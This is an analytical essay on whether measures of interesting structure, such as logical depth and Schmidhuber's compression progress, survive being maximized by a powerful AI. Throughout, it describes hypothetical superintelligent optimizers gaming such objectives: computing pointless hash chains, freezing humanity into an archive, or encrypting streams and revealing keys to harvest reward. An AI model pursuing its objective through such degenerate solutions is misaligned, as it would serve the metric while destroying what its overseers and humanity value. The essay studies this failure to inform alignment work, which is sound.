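# Can any formula for interesting structure survive a strong optimizer?

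## Measuring interesting structure and maximizing the measure

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the computer programs that can produce it. One of its older problems is to say what separates an organized object from a trivial one. A string of a million zeros seems trivial, and so does a record of a million coin tosses, though the two have almost nothing else in common. A genome does not seem trivial, and neither does a table of the positions of the moon and planets on every night of the coming century. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed several formulas to measure the difference.

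A formula for interesting structure gives every object a score that should track how rich, meaningful or interesting the object is. People have mostly used such formulas to measure things that already exist. A formula faces a harder test when it becomes the goal of an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for the object or action with the highest score. This test has some practical relevance because several people have suggested interestingness, complexity or compression as a goal for a very capable AI.

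The IBM physicist Charles Bennett set out the puzzle in 1988, in a passage that *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) reprints. He counted a random sequence, a sequence of zeros, a perfect crystal and a gas as trivial, and the human body and the digits of π as nontrivial. He then asked what makes a message valuable. A table of planetary positions contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions used to calculate it, but it saves its owner the calculation. Bennett called this kind of content "buried redundancy", meaning things the receiver could have worked out unaided, but only with considerable effort. He viewed the genome similarly, and *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes his thesis that the most probable explanation of a natural DNA sequence is an extremely long evolutionary process.

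### Why the simplest formula rewards noise

The natural starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string x. In symbols, K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }, where U is a fixed universal computer and |p| is the length of the program p.

The Python program `print("0" * 1000000)` prints the million zeros and is only 20 characters, or 160 bits, long. A typical record of a million coin tosses has no pattern that would allow a much shorter description, so its shortest program has to contain the whole record and is about a million bits long. The choice of language hardly matters, because attaching an interpreter turns a program in one language into a program in another, and the interpreter adds the same number of bits for every string.

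*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument to show that almost every string resembles the coin tosses. There are 2^n strings of n bits but at most 2^(n−c) self-delimiting programs of length n − c or less, and each program prints at most one string. So at most one string in 2^c has a program at least c bits shorter than itself. For c = 20, that is fewer than one string in a million.

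Suppose an optimizer must produce the n-bit string with the highest Kolmogorov complexity. It hardly needs to search, because a string generated by n coin tosses will almost certainly score at least n − 20 bits. This random string is a first example of a degenerate solution, an object that scores very high on a criterion but lacks what the criterion was meant to capture.

A genome has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the coin tosses. Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe* that a working genome is partly constrained by the need to keep an organism alive, which lowers its information content. The information that remains reflects the "frozen accidents" of evolution, choices that could as well have gone the other way. Kolmogorov complexity therefore measures the randomness left in the genome rather than its organization.

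Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) say in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that a better measure should be low for both simple and random objects, and large only for objects that are neither. Four refinements recur in the literature.

Bennett's own proposal, logical depth, uses a program's running time instead of its length. The depth of a string is roughly the time needed to produce it by the fastest program that is at most a few bits longer than the shortest one. A string of zeros and a record of coin tosses are both shallow, because their shortest programs produce them quickly.

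Sophistication also measures program length, but it counts only the part of an object's shortest description that captures its regularities and leaves out the random detail. For a string of coin tosses, that part specifies little more than the string's length, so the score is close to zero.

Compression progress is the number of bits an observer saves on its stored data by learning to compress the data better, so an object scores zero once the observer has nothing left to learn from it.

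Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Data that has structure for one observer can look like noise to another with less computing power.

### Pseudorandom generators and hash functions

All four refinements give low scores to plain zeros and coin tosses. The harder cases are objects built with cryptography to look very different from what they are.

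A pseudorandom generator G is a program that stretches a short secret seed of length k into a long string that looks random to anyone without the seed. Formally, let D be any algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input length) and outputs 1 when it classifies a string as random. The probability that D outputs 1 on a string from G must differ only negligibly from the probability that it outputs 1 on a truly random string, meaning that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as k grows. Equivalently, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit of G's output from the earlier bits noticeably better than by guessing.

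A pseudorandom generator can expand a 256-bit seed into a billion bits of output. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, because the generator's code and the seed together form a program that produces it. To an observer without the seed, the output looks like a billion bits of noise. Such generators are in everyday use. Finzi and colleagues describe how the numerical library JAX produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

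A hash function is a fast function that turns an input of any size into a fixed-length, random-looking output. Cryptographers believe that good hash functions have no shortcut and no practical inverse. A hash chain is the sequence x, h(x), h(h(x)), and so on, produced by repeatedly applying such a function h to its own output. The rule fits on one line, but the only known way to find the billionth term is to compute all the terms before it.

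The security of these tools remains a conjecture. Pseudorandom generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and nobody has proved that any function is one-way. After decades of attempts to break candidate functions, researchers commonly assume that one-way functions exist, and several constructions in later sections depend on this assumption.

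### What changes when a measure becomes a goal

The Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once someone makes it a target. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to interestingness in *OMNI*. Researchers who build open-ended learning systems have tried many explicit measures of novelty and diversity, but optimizing them often produces output that meets the definition and misses its purpose. For instance, an agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless variations that differ only on the surface.

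The effect arises because measuring and maximizing apply the score to different sets of objects. Let c(x) be the score of an object x and v(x) its real worth. Someone who measures with c relies on high c(x) tending to go with high v(x) among the objects that exist. Maximizing c means picking the highest-scoring x among all possible objects, where that correlation is not guaranteed to hold. Far more objects are possible than exist. For example, there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and people have stored only a minuscule fraction of that number.

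The available sample is also biased. Evolution kept the organisms that worked, and people made and kept the things they had a use for. Hardly anyone archived the output of long calculations with no purpose. Things in the sample with a long computational history are therefore usually alive or made by people, and a criterion that responds to long histories will look excellent as long as it is tested only on that sample.

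*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses symmetry as an example. Humans score higher on symmetry than most things on a planet, because they have matching left and right sides and manufacture many wheels. But they are nowhere near the most symmetrical arrangement of the same atoms, so a machine that pursued only symmetry would have a reason to rearrange them. The page also gives an example from farming, where hens survived as a species because they are the best egg producers people have. Their high score did not protect anything a hen might want. Farmers kept hens in the cheapest conditions and bred them for output, and some modern meat chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk.

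### Interestingness as a goal for AI

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on artificial systems that seek compression progress. His *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) argues that one drive, the search for data whose regularities the observer has not yet learned, explains curiosity in infants, mathematicians, artists and machines. He has also drawn a conclusion about the future from ideas of this kind, summarized in the headline of The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He was more guarded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* (December 2018), where he expected AIs to be fascinated by life at first, to lose interest once they understood it, and in the long run to find other AIs the most interesting source of information. This later prediction fits his formula better than the headline does, because compression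 progress is a rate of learning and falls to zero when the learning is complete.

Bennett has proposed logical depth as a measure of good. In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) asks whether the theory of computation can determine, without reference to human preferences, what a civilization ought to preserve. Depth gives attractive answers for books, species, ecosystems and cultures, because losing the last copy destroys something very hard to replace. Bennett himself objects that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He suggests that averaging over consequences might answer this, since the bomb at Hiroshima destroyed a great deal of complexity in a few seconds. He doubts that such an ethics would appeal to many people.

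A contributor to the internet forum LessWrong applied the idea to AI in 2014. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* suggests the ratio D(u/h) / D(u) as a safe goal for an all-powerful machine. Here u is a future state of the universe, h is a record of human history so far, D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that has h as a free input. The proposer hoped the machine would favour futures that continue what humanity had begun. One commenter suspected that the futures people would like best score fairly high on the ratio but not highest. The proposer agreed, but claimed that such a machine would at least not threaten human existence, partly because depth is so hard to compute that the machine would be slowed down. Another commenter replied that a machine that counts smiling faces through a camera would also give good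 futures a high score, though not the top one.

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, is the best-known advocate of the general view. In July 2023, he said that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes him comparing Earth with Mars, and he returned to the comparison in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because that is more interesting than a lot of rocks. Patel objected that rocks were the wrong comparison, because the AI could turn the same atoms into something more interesting than people.

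Musk answered that the matter in human bodies and cities would make only a minuscule number of extra robots, all identical to the existing ones, while the information associated with humanity would be lost forever. The argument has some force against an AI that would cover the Earth with copies of one machine, because any criterion with steeply diminishing returns to repetition would count against that plan.

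The argument has much less force against an AI that varies what it builds. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why an AI with a taste for variety would not just make its robots different from one another. He insists that one has to think about maximization, not just a comparison with trivial alternatives. He adds that an AI might keep humans but reshape them to be as interesting to it as possible, which they would probably not enjoy. Musk offered only probabilities. The exchange shows which comparison matters, but the result remains open because neither side wrote down a criterion and worked out what would maximize it.

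### Three questions for the evidence

Three questions determine whether a given criterion can survive a strong optimizer. Does a degenerate solution score as high as anything people value? Would an optimizer find that solution before finding something valuable? Would repairing the criterion remove the degenerate solution, or would another take its place?

Whether a high-scoring but worthless object exists is a mathematical question. One sound construction is enough to prove that it does, by describing an object, calculating its score and showing that nothing in it is worth having. No later experiment can overturn that result, though the proof may depend on an unproved assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions.

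Constructing a degenerate object that ranks highest does not show that an optimizer will reach it. Experiments with simulated evolution and learning agents record what real searches reached and in what order. If a weak search finds a degenerate solution, a strong one presumably can too, but a weak search's failure to find one is poor evidence that a strong search would also fail. General theorems help to fill this gap by giving conditions under which harder optimization of an imperfect measure must eventually reduce real value, but they do not establish whether a given criterion meets those conditions.

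In the LessWrong thread, a commenter worried that a machine pursuing depth would overwrite people with a program that solves logic puzzles. The proposer replied that such a program raises the denominator, D(u), and so lowers the ratio. The commenter then turned to the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message bit by bit with a random key, so that the result is pure noise to anyone without the key. The record of human history is full of random detail that could serve as a key. Suppose a machine combines that detail with the output of some enormous, pointless computation. The result alone is noise, which is shallow, so D(u) is small. But a computer that has the record can recover the output, so D(u/h) is huge. The denominator therefore fails to rule out this pointless computation. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, gives the same combination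 as an example of two shallow objects that are deep relative to each other.

One failed repair does not show that every repair will fail. Philosophical arguments address whether any formula short of a full account of human values could be enough. They can expose a gap in the reasoning behind a proposal, but they seldom rule out a repair that nobody has thought of yet. Zhang and colleagues favour a different repair, which replaces the written formula with a model that has learned human judgements of what is interesting from large amounts of text. Experiments can test how far an optimizer can maximize such a learned criterion before its output departs from what people would choose, at least for optimizers as strong as those researchers have tried.

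## Mathematical constructions: hash chains and logical depth

Logical depth is a good criterion to test first. Bennett has offered it as a measure of good, and a hash chain seems well suited to exploiting it, since the chain has a one-line description and its running time can be arbitrarily long. Whether a hash chain is deep depends on the definition of depth and on which parts of the chain one keeps.

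### The definition and the reasons for it

Let time(p) be the number of steps that a program p runs on the universal computer U. Under the definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, a string x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Bennett also gives the condition in symbols:

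If U(p) = x and time(p) < d, then there is a program q with U(q) = p and |q| < |p| − s.

The compression applies to the program p, not to x. One of Bennett's examples is the second million digits of π. A program p that stores these digits prints them quickly, but it is about 3.3 million bits long. A much shorter program q could generate p, because the stored digits follow from a formula. The storing program is therefore compressible by about three million bits, so its speed does not make the digits shallow. A short program that computes π, discards the first million digits and prints the next million is almost incompressible, so its running time does put an upper limit on the digits' depth. Known methods compute n digits of π in time that grows only slightly faster than n, which makes these digits less deep than they look.

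Bennett's reasons come from the philosophy of science. He treats the programs that print x as rival explanations of how x came about, and the shortest one as the most plausible. Its running time is the number of steps in the most plausible history of x. A program that can be compressed by s bits corresponds to an explanation with s bits of ad hoc assumptions. Bennett also gives a statistical version, in which U is fed coin tosses and only the runs that print x are considered. The string is d-deep with s bits of significance if fewer than one in 2^s of those runs finish within d steps. A claim that x arose that quickly therefore assumes a coincidence less likely than s tails in a row.

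On this account, a fossil is deep because it could plausibly have come only from a long evolution. An old rock is usually shallow, even though its isotopes may prove that it is a billion years old, because so little happened in those years that a computer can simulate them quickly.

The parameter s keeps the measure stable. Suppose the shortest program for x is slow, and a fast program is one bit longer. If only the shortest program counted, that one bit would make x deep, and a small change to U could make it shallow again. Including s in the definition makes depth a function of s. A larger s allows programs with more wasted bits, which can run faster, so depth falls as s rises. Bennett advised using the measure only for strings longer than a few thousand bits, roughly the length of a program that makes one simple universal computer imitate another.

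Another measure, computational depth, uses the same curve but fixes a time limit and counts the extra bits a program needs to meet it. Antunes (2008), in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency*, derives a quantitative relation between the two measures using randomness deficiency, the number of bits by which a string falls short of being incompressible. Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, proved that sophistication is equivalent to depth for infinite strings, up to a constant and a suitable translation.

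Objects easily inherit depth from whatever produced them. Bennett once picked up a beer-can pull-tab and argued that it was nearly as deep as the civilization that made the beer, because nothing simpler would plausibly have produced it. When a listener asked how the pull-tab compared with the Alhambra, Bennett answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". This answer is sensible if depth measures evidence about the past, but awkward if it is meant to measure value.

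### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted any measure of organized complexity to obey a slow growth law, which says that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with very low probability. In his example, a bacterium dropped into a flask of sterile nutrient soon fills it with descendants. The law allows this because the bacterium was already deep and copying it adds little depth. Without the bacterium, life would have to originate in the flask, which cannot happen quickly.

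The proof for logical depth starts with a program r of k bits that turns x into y in t steps. Let p be any program that prints x in fewer than d steps. Running p and then r prints y in fewer than d + t steps. If y is (d + t)-deep with s bits of significance, this combined program must be compressible by s bits. At most about k of those bits can come from r, so p is compressible by about s − k bits. This holds for every such p, so x was already d-deep with about s − k bits of significance. Random choices do not help much either, because coin tosses add bits that are almost certainly incompressible.

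Under the law, an optimizer cannot fake depth. Whatever it makes, N steps of work can produce an object at most about N steps deep, unless there is already something deep to copy. The law does not restrict what those steps compute.

### Which parts of a hash chain are deep

Suppose an optimizer applies a hash function with 256-bit outputs T times, starting from a string of zeros, and keeps only the last output. A program can print this output by storing it, which takes about 256 bits however large T is. A program that runs the chain has to contain the code of the hash function and may well be longer. Even on a computer with the hash function built in, the storing program is at most 256 bits longer than the shortest program, far below the few thousand bits that Bennett considered safe. The last output alone is therefore almost no evidence of how much computation produced it.

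Keeping every output removes this problem but creates another. A chain of N outputs is 256N bits long, so storing it is very wasteful. But any program needs about 256N steps to write it out. The program that runs the chain is slower only by a constant factor, the time to compute one hash relative to the time to write 256 bits. Universal computers differ by more than this. Bennett mentions that one may need t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t.

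The construction works if the optimizer keeps m outputs spaced T rounds apart and throws away everything between them. The string is then 256m bits long, but computing it takes mT rounds. A program can save time by storing some of the outputs. Each stored output costs 256 bits and saves the T rounds that lead up to it, so storing j of them saves jT rounds at a cost of 256j bits. All of those bits are waste, because the chain determines them. A program that may waste at most s bits can store s/256 outputs and has to compute the rest:

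depth at significance s ≈ (m − s/256) × T rounds.

For example, let m = 1,000, T = 2^40 and s = 25,600. The string is 256,000 bits long. Computing the full chain takes 1,000 × 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^15, rounds, which is about three and a half years at ten million rounds a second. With 25,600 bits to waste, a program can store 100 outputs but must still do 900 × 2^40, or about 9.9 × 10^14, rounds. At s = 128,000 the depth falls to 500 × 2^40 rounds, and at s = 256,000 no depth is left because a program can store the whole string.

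The optimizer can make the string deeper without making it longer. Replacing 2^40 with 2^41 in the program doubles the depth and hardly changes the description. The depth is limited because a 256-bit hash function that behaves like a random one returns to an earlier value after about 2^128 rounds. A hash function with longer outputs raises this limit.

Bennett noted that depth also depends on whether U is serial or parallel. A parallel computer can start from all the stored outputs at once. With 100 stored outputs evenly spread, it needs to compute only about nine outputs in a row after each, so the depth of the example falls from 900T to about 9T. The chain remains deep, since 9T is still about 10^13 successive rounds, but wasting bits reduces the depth much more than it does on a serial computer.

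All of this assumes that hashing has no shortcut: no program of moderate length can get from one kept output to the next in many fewer than T rounds, and no hint much shorter than 256 bits can replace a stored output. A cleverly chosen hint might save some bits, so the 256 in the formula is approximate. Nobody has proved this assumption for any hash function. Even if one-way functions exist, that would not be enough, because a function can be hard to invert and still easy to iterate.

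If the assumption holds, the chain outscores the things people value. The slow growth law limits anything made from shallow materials in N steps to a depth of about N. The chain in the example reaches 90 percent of that limit, at a significance level of a tenth of its length. A forest or a city that took the same number of steps to produce would probably fall well short, because much of what happens in it leaves no trace, and a good program could skip much of the rest.

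A commenter on the LessWrong post *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* similarly argued that physics and human brains are both inefficient computers, so the shortest computational path to a given state of the world would probably bypass them. The proposer replied that one could define depth with a universal computer that simulates physics, since nothing built from our physics could run faster than it. But machines built from our physics can simulate parts of it faster than they happen. A computer can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead in well under a second. And if some kind of chemistry did pack more computational steps into a gram of matter than a chip does, an optimizer could use that chemistry for pointless computation too.

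The same problem, that depth does not depend on content, came up in the earlier thread *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*. A commenter imagined a world where people are enslaved as the moving parts of a giant computer. The proposer contrasted it with a world where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition, and expected the second world to have more depth relative to humanity. The commenter saw no reason for any predictable difference in depth. The hash chain supports the commenter, at least for plain depth, which counts the computational steps an object is evidence of, regardless of what they compute.

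### What can be proved about depth

Bennett describes a deep and worthless string that needs no cryptography and does not depend on the hash chain's unproved assumption. An algorithm simulates every program for up to 2^N steps and records how likely a randomly typed program is to print each N-bit string within that time. It then prints the first N-bit string, in alphabetical order, whose probability is below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(N/2) of the 2^N strings can reach the threshold.

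The instructions for finding this string are short, but by construction no fast program is likely to print it. It is 2^N-deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of significance, where c is the length of the search program. For N = 10,000, the string would fit on a page, and its depth would be about 10^3,010 steps. By the slow growth law, nothing the observable universe has produced comes anywhere near that depth. The string's only distinction is that it is the first one in the list that is hard enough to produce.

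This proves that the deepest objects are ones nobody would want. It does not show that an optimizer would find them, because the search takes memory exponential in N and time doubly exponential in N. Bennett called it "utterly nonphysical". The hash chain is the practical counterpart because it is easy to build, but nobody can prove that it is deep.

Proving that long hash chains are deep would require proving that PSPACE is larger than P. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger, but nobody has proved it. A hash chain runs for a very long time in very little memory. If P and PSPACE were equal, some method could jump far ahead in any such computation, so long chains would not be deep. For this reason, as *What increases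 when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* explains, nobody can exhibit a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses. Bennett avoids this obstacle by assuming that cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist. It follows that some processes produce deep objects efficiently, in time polynomial in the depth.

Depth is also uncomputable. With exponential effort, one can prove that a string is deep by finding a compression for every fast program that prints it. One cannot in general prove that a string is shallow, because that would require proving that some fast program is incompressible. The LessWrong proposer hoped that the difficulty of computing depth would slow a depth-maximizing machine. The hash chain removes most of that protection, because a machine that assumes its hash function is secure can predict the chain's depth with one line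 of arithmetic and does not need to evaluate the depth of anything else.

### Long computations with shallow results

Some objects take a long time to produce but are still logically shallow. A time-lock puzzle, which the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed in 1996, is meant to keep a message secret for a chosen number of years. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get n, and asks for the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by n. The only known method for a solver without the primes is to start from 2 and square t times in a row, keeping the remainder after division by n each time. The creator, who knows the primes, can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), and then needs only a few thousand multiplications. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle that required nearly 80 trillion squarings. The programmer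 Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of continuous computing.

Suppose a file contains n and a thousand of these remainders, widely spaced along the sequence of squarings. To anyone without the primes, the file looks like the hash chain. But two 1,024-bit primes take no more room than their 2,048-bit product, so a program can contain p and q instead of n without getting longer. That program finishes quickly, so the file is shallow. Depth depends on the best explanation that exists, even if no one can find it. A hash function with such a secret shortcut would also produce shallow chains, and an optimizer that did not know the shortcut would overestimate the depth of its output.

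Proofs of sequential work are closer to the hash chain. In these protocols, one party convinces another that it has carried out about N successive hash computations since receiving a random challenge, and the other party checks only a small sample of them. The spaced outputs of a hash chain are a cruder certificate. Checking them takes as many hash computations as making them, although a thousand computers can each check one stretch at the same time. With proofs of sequential work, cryptographers can produce compact evidence of long computation on demand, from work that has no other use.

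The busy beaver problem is to find the longest time that a machine with a given number of internal states can run before it halts, if it starts on a blank tape. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the longest-running five-state machine that halts does so after exactly 47,176,870 steps. Its final tape reads 101, then 001 repeated 4,095 times, then 1. The Python program `print("101" + "001"*4095 + "1")` writes the same 12,289 symbols in a tiny fraction of the time. The program is about 30 characters long, so it is at most a couple of hundred bits longer than the shortest description. The tape is therefore shallow by any standard that Bennett would accept, despite the 47 million steps that produced it.

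Bennett calls a string ambitious, as distinct from deep, if a universal computer given it as input runs for a long time before halting. The short program for the hash chain is ambitious, but it contains no evidence that anyone has run it, and like every minimal program it is nearly incompressible and therefore shallow. A criterion that rewarded ambition would be even easier to satisfy than one that rewarded depth, because an optimizer could write the program without doing the long computation that depth requires.

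### Wise objects and answer tables

Bennett's other category looks more promising as a repair. He calls an object wise if it is deep and if "a large and interesting family of other deep objects" is shallow relative to it, meaning that those objects are easy to compute from it. This seems to exclude the hash chain, which doesn't help compute anything except the same chain.

His own examples of wisdom are answer tables for hard problems. One is K, an infinite list that records whether each program halts. Another lists the answers to an NP-complete problem, such as whether each logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. A computer with a long enough stretch of either list could look up answers that would otherwise take enormous work to find.

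A table has to be usable as well as informative. Chaitin's Ω is the probability that a universal computer halts when its program is chosen by coin tosses. The first n binary digits of Ω contain enough information to determine which programs of up to n bits halt, and the same information takes about 2^n bits of K. Bennett explains how to extract it by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−k) to a total whenever a k-bit program halts. Once the total reaches the first n digits of Ω, any program of up to n bits that is still running will never halt. The method works but is hopelessly slow. Ω itself is shallow and algorithmically random, so it is not wise.

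Theorems link this kind of usefulness to depth. *Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) replaces the uncomputable definition of depth with one based on polynomial-time computation, and proves that under this definition the counterpart of the halting list for problems solvable in exponential time is deep. An object that helps with many hard problems must be deep, roughly because, by the slow growth law, a shallow object can't quickly yield deep answers. The converse is false, since the hash chain is deep but useless.

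An optimizer that maximized wisdom would therefore turn matter into answer tables. That is a better outcome than hash chains, because such a table would be valuable to mathematicians. Many open conjectures claim that no number has a certain property, and a short program can search for a counterexample. A list of which programs halt would settle every such conjecture whose program it covers. But the criterion doesn't require anyone to read the list, and a mathematician would take up room that could hold more answers.

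The criterion may fail even before the question of useful tables arises, because it relies on the word "interesting". If an optimizer only counts the deep objects that a candidate makes easy, it can collect a million hash chains from different starting points in one file. Any selection of these chains is a deep string, but a computer that holds the file can copy the selection out at once, so it is shallow relative to the file. The file makes about 2^1,000,000 deep strings easy, and all of them are pointless. Requiring the family of strings to be interesting would disqualify the file, but the criterion was supposed to supply a formula for what is interesting.

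### Depth relative to a description of humanity

The LessWrong proposer's second attempt to tie depth to people replaces the ratio D(u/h) / D(u) with a difference. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* recommends that a very powerful machine maximize

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

where D(u/h) is again the depth of the universe u for a computer that has h, and h now describes humanity when the machine is switched on. The proposer imagined h as a thorough physical and cultural record, with DNA, brains, technology and perhaps all of recorded history. Human values would be in there somewhere, even if nobody could point to them.

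The argument for g compares two futures of equal depth. In one, the processes that make up humanity continue for a few thousand years. In the other, geometric crystals cover the Earth and power a spreading grey goo. Having the record h makes the human future much faster to compute, so D(u/h) is well below D(u) and g is high. The record doesn't help compute the crystal future, so D(u/h) equals D(u) and g is zero. As with the ratio, the proposer claimed only that humanity would survive.

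A commenter replied that the machine would apply an iterated hash to h and tile the universe with the result. Another compared this to key stretching, the practice of hashing a password many times to slow down guessing. The result would be much easier to compute with h than without it, although the computation would use nothing interesting about people. The proposer was not convinced and thought a lot depended on whether the hashed value was algorithmically random. A further reply was that hashing once and then tiling would leave the universe at a finite depth and so could not maximize g. The answer was that the machine would keep hashing rather than literally tile.

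Neither side worked out the scores. Hashing h in the ordinary way scores badly. The first hash reduces the whole record to 256 bits, and everything after that depends only on those bits. A near-minimal program for the result can store them and contain nothing else about humanity. Access to the record then shortens the program by 256 bits but saves no running time, so D(u) and D(u/h) are almost equal and g is close to zero.

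The machine does better if it stretches h without losing any of it, for instance by repeatedly scrambling the full record with a reversible cipher. The shortest way to produce the result then includes computing h. If the scrambling takes L steps, D(u) is about D(h) + L, while D(u/h) is about L. The difference is about D(h) whatever L is, so more scrambling gains nothing.

The same limit applies to every possible future. Take a fast near-minimal program for h and another that turns h into u. Running the first and then the second prints u in D(h) + D(u/h) steps. So D(u) is at most about D(h) + D(u/h), and g(u) is at most about D(h). The proposer had stated an equivalent inequality in the earlier thread, qualified with "roughly speaking", but had not used it to bound the score.

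The commenter was therefore wrong about what maximizes g, but a frozen copy of h, which does reach the limit, is hardly better. Its depth is D(h), and a computer that already has h can print it at once. A copy scrambled once with a fixed key also reaches the limit, though it would look like noise to anyone who found it. A living humanity that continued for thousands of years would score about the same, as long as the shortest way to compute it still went through h. It might score lower, because living people forget and overwrite things, and each loss could make it possible to skip some of the work in h. A machine that maximized g would have no reason to prefer the living version, and it could guard an archive more easily.

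Another commenter imagined a machine that put people into stasis pods and then superheated the moon. The proposer answered that heat is not depth, and that the machine could do better by freezing humanity and building a fractal grey goo, which would make D(u/h) roughly D(u) − D(h). Substituting that estimate into the formula gives g = D(h), the same score as freezing humanity and building nothing.

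These results strengthen a simpler objection from the comments on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*. A commenter asked why anyone who could specify h would not just instruct the machine to keep h in existence. As far as the rough bound shows, g amounts to that instruction. Nearly all of g's effect comes from the description h, and the depth terms do not distinguish people from a record of them.

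The proposer also suggested a variant, g*, which replaces depth with a weighted average of the running times of all programs that print the string, giving simpler programs more weight. This average is infinite if a program of k bits gets the usual weight of 2^(−k). A program for x can run any irrelevant program that halts before printing x, and the longest running time of an n-bit program that halts grows faster than any computable function of n, and therefore faster than the weights shrink. Both terms of g* are therefore infinite, and their difference is undefined. Averaging the reciprocals of the running times would avoid this, because very slow programs would then contribute almost nothing.

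The bound of D(h) depends on the significance level of each depth, which is the number of wasted bits it allows. When two programs run one after the other, their waste adds up, so the bound holds if D(u) is allowed roughly as many wasted bits as D(h) and D(u/h) combined. If all three depths use the same level s, a machine can exceed the bound. Suppose s is 25,600 and the machine places 99 widely spaced hash outputs beside a copy of h. A computer that has h can use its whole allowance to store the outputs, so D(u/h) stays tiny. A computer without h must use the same allowance both to produce h and to store the outputs. If the fast route to h already uses up most of it, the computer must either run the hash chain or produce h by a slower, less wasteful route, and either one raises D(u) above D(h). The limit is then the depth of h at a much lower significance level, which could be far greater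 than D(h), and the machine approaches it by computing hashes that have nothing to do with humanity.

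## Mathematical constructions: secrets revealed to a compressor

An optimizer can raise logical depth by computing a long hash chain, because logical depth measures past computation. The same chain produces very little compression progress, which measures how much an observer learns. An observer who knows the rule and the starting value has nothing left to learn from the chain, and it looks like noise to an observer who knows neither. But an optimizer can exploit compression progress by arranging, with almost no effort, for a single discovery to save the observer an enormous number of bits.

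### Schmidhuber's formula

Schmidhuber describes an observer that stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps looking for a shorter way to encode it. Some data D is beautiful to the observer if it needs few bits to encode D. But a beautiful thing may be boring, because the observer may have known its pattern for years. Interestingness is the rate at which beauty B grows as the observer's state O(t) changes:

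I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

A computer works in steps, so the derivative becomes a difference. Let h be the history up to and including step t + 1, let p(t) be the observer's compressor at step t, and let C(p, h) be the cost in bits of encoding h with p. The reward is

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h).

Both compressors encode the same history, so the reward measures how much the compressor has improved. Newton's law of gravity let physicists encode their records of falling objects in far fewer bits, and general relativity saved more by explaining the deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery.

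The formula gives no reward for watching something completely predictable or completely random. An observer that always sits in the dark soon predicts everything it sees, so its compressor has no room to improve. There is no improvement with white noise either, because the observer can't predict it and never gets better at doing so. Schmidhuber's first curious systems, in 1990, received a reward for prediction errors, which meant they could earn reward by watching noise. In 1991 he began to reward improvement in prediction instead.

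Schmidhuber offers two ways to score a program p that recomputes the history. The first is the program's length, l(p). The second also counts running time: l(p) + log₂ τ(p), where τ(p) is the number of steps p takes. Under the second measure, shortening the program by one bit lowers the score as much as halving its running time.

### A stream and its key

Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, lists the recording in *Singularity Summit*. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford in 2016, Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber proposed better compression of environmental data as the goal for an AI, because science and art both bring it about. Yudkowsky recalls agreeing about science in the question period,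 but saying that a machine would score higher by encrypting streams of ones and zeros and then revealing the key.

Suppose a device picks a random 128-bit key and uses it to encrypt a trillion ones. The observer records the output, finds no pattern in it and has to store all 10^12 bits uncompressed. Then the device displays the key. The observer can now replace the stored stream with the key, the code of the cipher and an instruction to write a trillion ones, which together take perhaps a few thousand bits. This shortens the compressed history by nearly 10^12 bits, all of which count as reward.

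Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at roughly 10^5 bits per second. At that rate, 10^12 bits is 116 days of experience. By his definition, displaying the key would be a spectacular discovery, although the observer would learn only 128 random bits.

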